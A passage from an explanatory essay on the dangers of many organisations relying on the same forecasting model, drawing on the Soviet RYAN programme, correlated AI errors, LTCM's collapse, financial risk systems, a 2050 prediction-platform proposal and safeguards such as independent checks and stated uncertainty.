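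Statements by Soviet leaders support his view. In 1981 Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

Other documents suggest that the fear was real. The National Security Archive concludes that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a first strike "to varying degrees". An earlier release from the Archive includes evidence that some leaders may have exaggerated the danger to stop NATO from deploying new missiles. Fischer judged in 1997 that the fears were genuine, but after seeing the East German files, he wrote that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables had mesmerised him and other commentators, and that a more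 balanced view was now possible.

Part of the dispute may arise because the name RYAN covers several things. The computer model dates from 1979 and the first instructions to stations from 1981, but East Germany began collecting for it in earnest only in 1985. There is fairly strong evidence that RYAN encouraged alarming and worthless reports, but only weak evidence that it brought the Soviet Union close to launching a nuclear attack, and Andropov and Gromyko evidently kept using their own judgement.

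### Ten forecasters or ten copies

RYAN served one alliance, but when many organisations rely on the same model, they risk common-mode failure, where they all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten banks each need to forecast whether a borrower will default, and each forecast has a 20% chance of being wrong. The banks could use ten forecasters whose errors are independent, or ten copies of one forecaster.

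| | Ten independent forecasters | Ten copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that are wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least six are wrong | 0.6% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 million | 20% |

A bank can't tell from its own record whether all ten banks share one model or use independent ones, because it is wrong 20% of the time either way. If the shared model were wrong only 10% of the time, every bank would have a good reason to switch to it. The chance that all ten are wrong at once would then rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.

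Real forecasters usually fall between these extremes. If n forecasts have the same typical squared error σ² and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the average forecast has an expected squared error of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the squared error by 36%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. No number of forecasters could reduce it by more than 40%.

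In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A government that buys forecasts from three companies may therefore get the same wrong forecast from all three.

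Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their mathematical model, firms that hire with a shared algorithm can end up with worse employees overall than if each had used its own less accurate method. One reason is that a good candidate whom the algorithm underrates has no second chance at another firm.

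### Risk models in finance

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management shows how a trusted model can fail when others have made similar bets. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. At the start of 1998 it had just under $5 billion of its own money and had borrowed about $125 billion, so losing around 4% of its assets' value would have wiped it out.

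In August Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors rushed to buy the safest bonds, and the price gaps widened in many markets at once. The fund's models had treated its bets as far more independent than they turned out to be. Banks and other funds held many of the same positions, and when they sold to reduce their own risk, they increased the fund's losses. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks, 14 of which put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse.

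The economist Jon Danielsson uses the term "endogenous risk" for the danger that traders create by reacting to each other. Suppose ten banks follow models that require them to sell a bond when its price becomes too volatile. If one bank sells, the price might fall by 0.2%. If all ten sell, it might fall by 2%, which makes the bond more volatile and triggers another round of selling. A model tested on years when banks sold at different times would badly underestimate this loss.

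Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could speed up such crises, so that what once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. They also expect AI to smooth out small fluctuations in normal times, which would make the system look safer than it is. In a future crisis, officials might not have the time they had in 1998 to bring the banks together.

Many investors already share some of their tools. The asset manager BlackRock sells a risk and trading system called Aladdin to other asset managers, insurers and pension funds. In 2020 the Financial Times found that about a third of Aladdin's clients alone held $21.6 trillion of assets on the system. A mistake in its standard risk calculations could affect many clients at once, although they can use their own assumptions and make their own decisions.

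### A proposal to predict the whole world

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a prediction system that would be shared far more widely than Aladdin. People, organisations and AI systems would register forecasts on a public platform, which would combine them in large simulations. Users could then search the future much as they now search the internet. One example is a question about Beijing's weather and rush-hour traffic on the evening of 5 July 2050, which is far beyond what current methods can predict in such detail.

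Zhang and colleagues warn that if the AI forecasters on their platform come from similar models and data, combining the forecasts will amplify the forecasters' shared mistakes. They also warn that if only a few simulators produce the platform's picture of the future, the simulators' biases will look like objective facts. They consider a wrong simulator ten times more dangerous than a single wrong prediction, since one faulty assumption can affect every future the simulator generates. They would reward forecasters whose errors differ from everyone else's, require several competing simulators, and score the simulators as well as the forecasters.

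The proposal's plan for scoring forecasts about the distant future could undermine these measures. Nobody can wait until 2050 to reward a forecaster, so the platform would give provisional scores based partly on how forecasts compare with those of other forecasters. If most of the others use the same model, someone who sees its mistake could score badly for decades. The proposal separates provisional scores from scores based on facts, which makes the problem visible but doesn't solve it.

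Zhang and colleagues also warn that a prediction can become less reliable once it is used as a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a government gives extra money to regions where unemployment is forecast to be low, and the forecast relies on the number of people registered as looking for work. A region could improve its forecast by moving people from the register onto short training courses, without anyone finding a job. Something similar happened in RYAN, where headquarters treated alarming reports as good work and received more of them.

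To limit such effects, the proposal recommends showing conditional forecasts for several scenarios side by side. It also recommends keeping dated copies of every set of forecasts so that researchers can see what changed. These ideas are sensible, but the platform does not exist yet, so nobody has tested them on it.

### Whether people would do better

A system that is wrong is worse than no system only if people would have judged better without it. RYAN's most damaging assumption, that a superior America might attack, came from people, and Fischer traces it partly to memories of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941. Human advisers can also all make the same mistake, especially if they read the same reports and fear the same boss.

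American analysts also misjudged the war scare. In 1984 they twice told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that the evidence did not justify such certainty. During Able Archer itself, American officers noticed the Soviet alert and chose not to raise their own. The Board thought the officers had made the right decision, but had relied on instinct because they had no useful guidance.

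A system that gives probabilities has an advantage over an adviser who speaks of "grave danger", because people can check its forecasts against events. Suppose RYAN had put the chance of an American attack at 10% a month. The chance of two years without an attack would then have been 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, so by 1983 its owners would have had good reason to doubt it. As it was, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet leaders waited more than two years for the attack, and its failure to come probably helped to change their minds.

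Scoring helps much less with smaller probabilities. If a system put the chance at 1% a month and was right, there would still be a 79% chance of two quiet years. Yet 1% a month is about 11% a year, which is enough to frighten a government. People will therefore usually find mistakes on everyday questions sooner with a scored system than with an unscored adviser, but not mistakes about the rare events that matter most here.

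### Which safeguards work

Competing models help only if they fail in different ways. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Most of the programs were very reliable over a million tests, but they failed together far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Anyone who relies on several AI forecasters should therefore check how often the forecasters have been wrong about the same questions, not just how many forecasters there are.

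Checking a system against a different kind of evidence is often more useful than checking it against another model. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles and partly because ground radars had detected nothing. The radars were a useful check because the sunlight that had triggered the satellite warning did not affect them.

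Published track records have exposed weaknesses in prediction systems. Open contests did this for earlier AI forecasters, and tests on unpublished results did it for digital twins. But a record protects users only on the kinds of question it covers, so a ministry should want separate scores for new crises, for forecasts made without a market price, and for cases in which the system disagreed with other sources.

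Some experimental evidence suggests that stating uncertainty helps. In a 2006 study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had pilots in a flight simulator use an automated aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots saw continuous updates on the aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to change their response when the aid's advice didn't work. But such updates are useful only if the system's confidence falls when it is wrong, and copies of one model can all be confidently wrong.

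Human review protects against a system's errors less than it seems to, because wrong advice can mislead the reviewer. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of computerised advice, mostly in medicine, and found that people who received wrong advice were about 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision than if they had received no advice. Reviewers lose some independence when they see the system's answer first, so an organisation could ask for their own estimates before showing it to them.

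For the most serious questions, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also recommended that analysts describe each plausible explanation, estimate its probability, and separately assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts think there is an 80% chance that Soviet alarm is propaganda and a 20% chance that it is real. If a provocative exercise carries a 1% risk of war when the alarm is real, the overall risk is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That risk could justify changing the exercise, even though the analysts think the alarm is probably propaganda.

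Delays can give people time to find a mistake, but they can also backfire. Stock exchanges temporarily stop trading when prices fall too far. China introduced such a rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors who expected a halt had rushed to sell before it began. Delay is hardest to arrange in a nuclear crisis. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that Soviet leaders would in most cases have had no more than ten minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. That would have been enough time to consult a second warning system, but not to investigate whether it shared the faults of the first.
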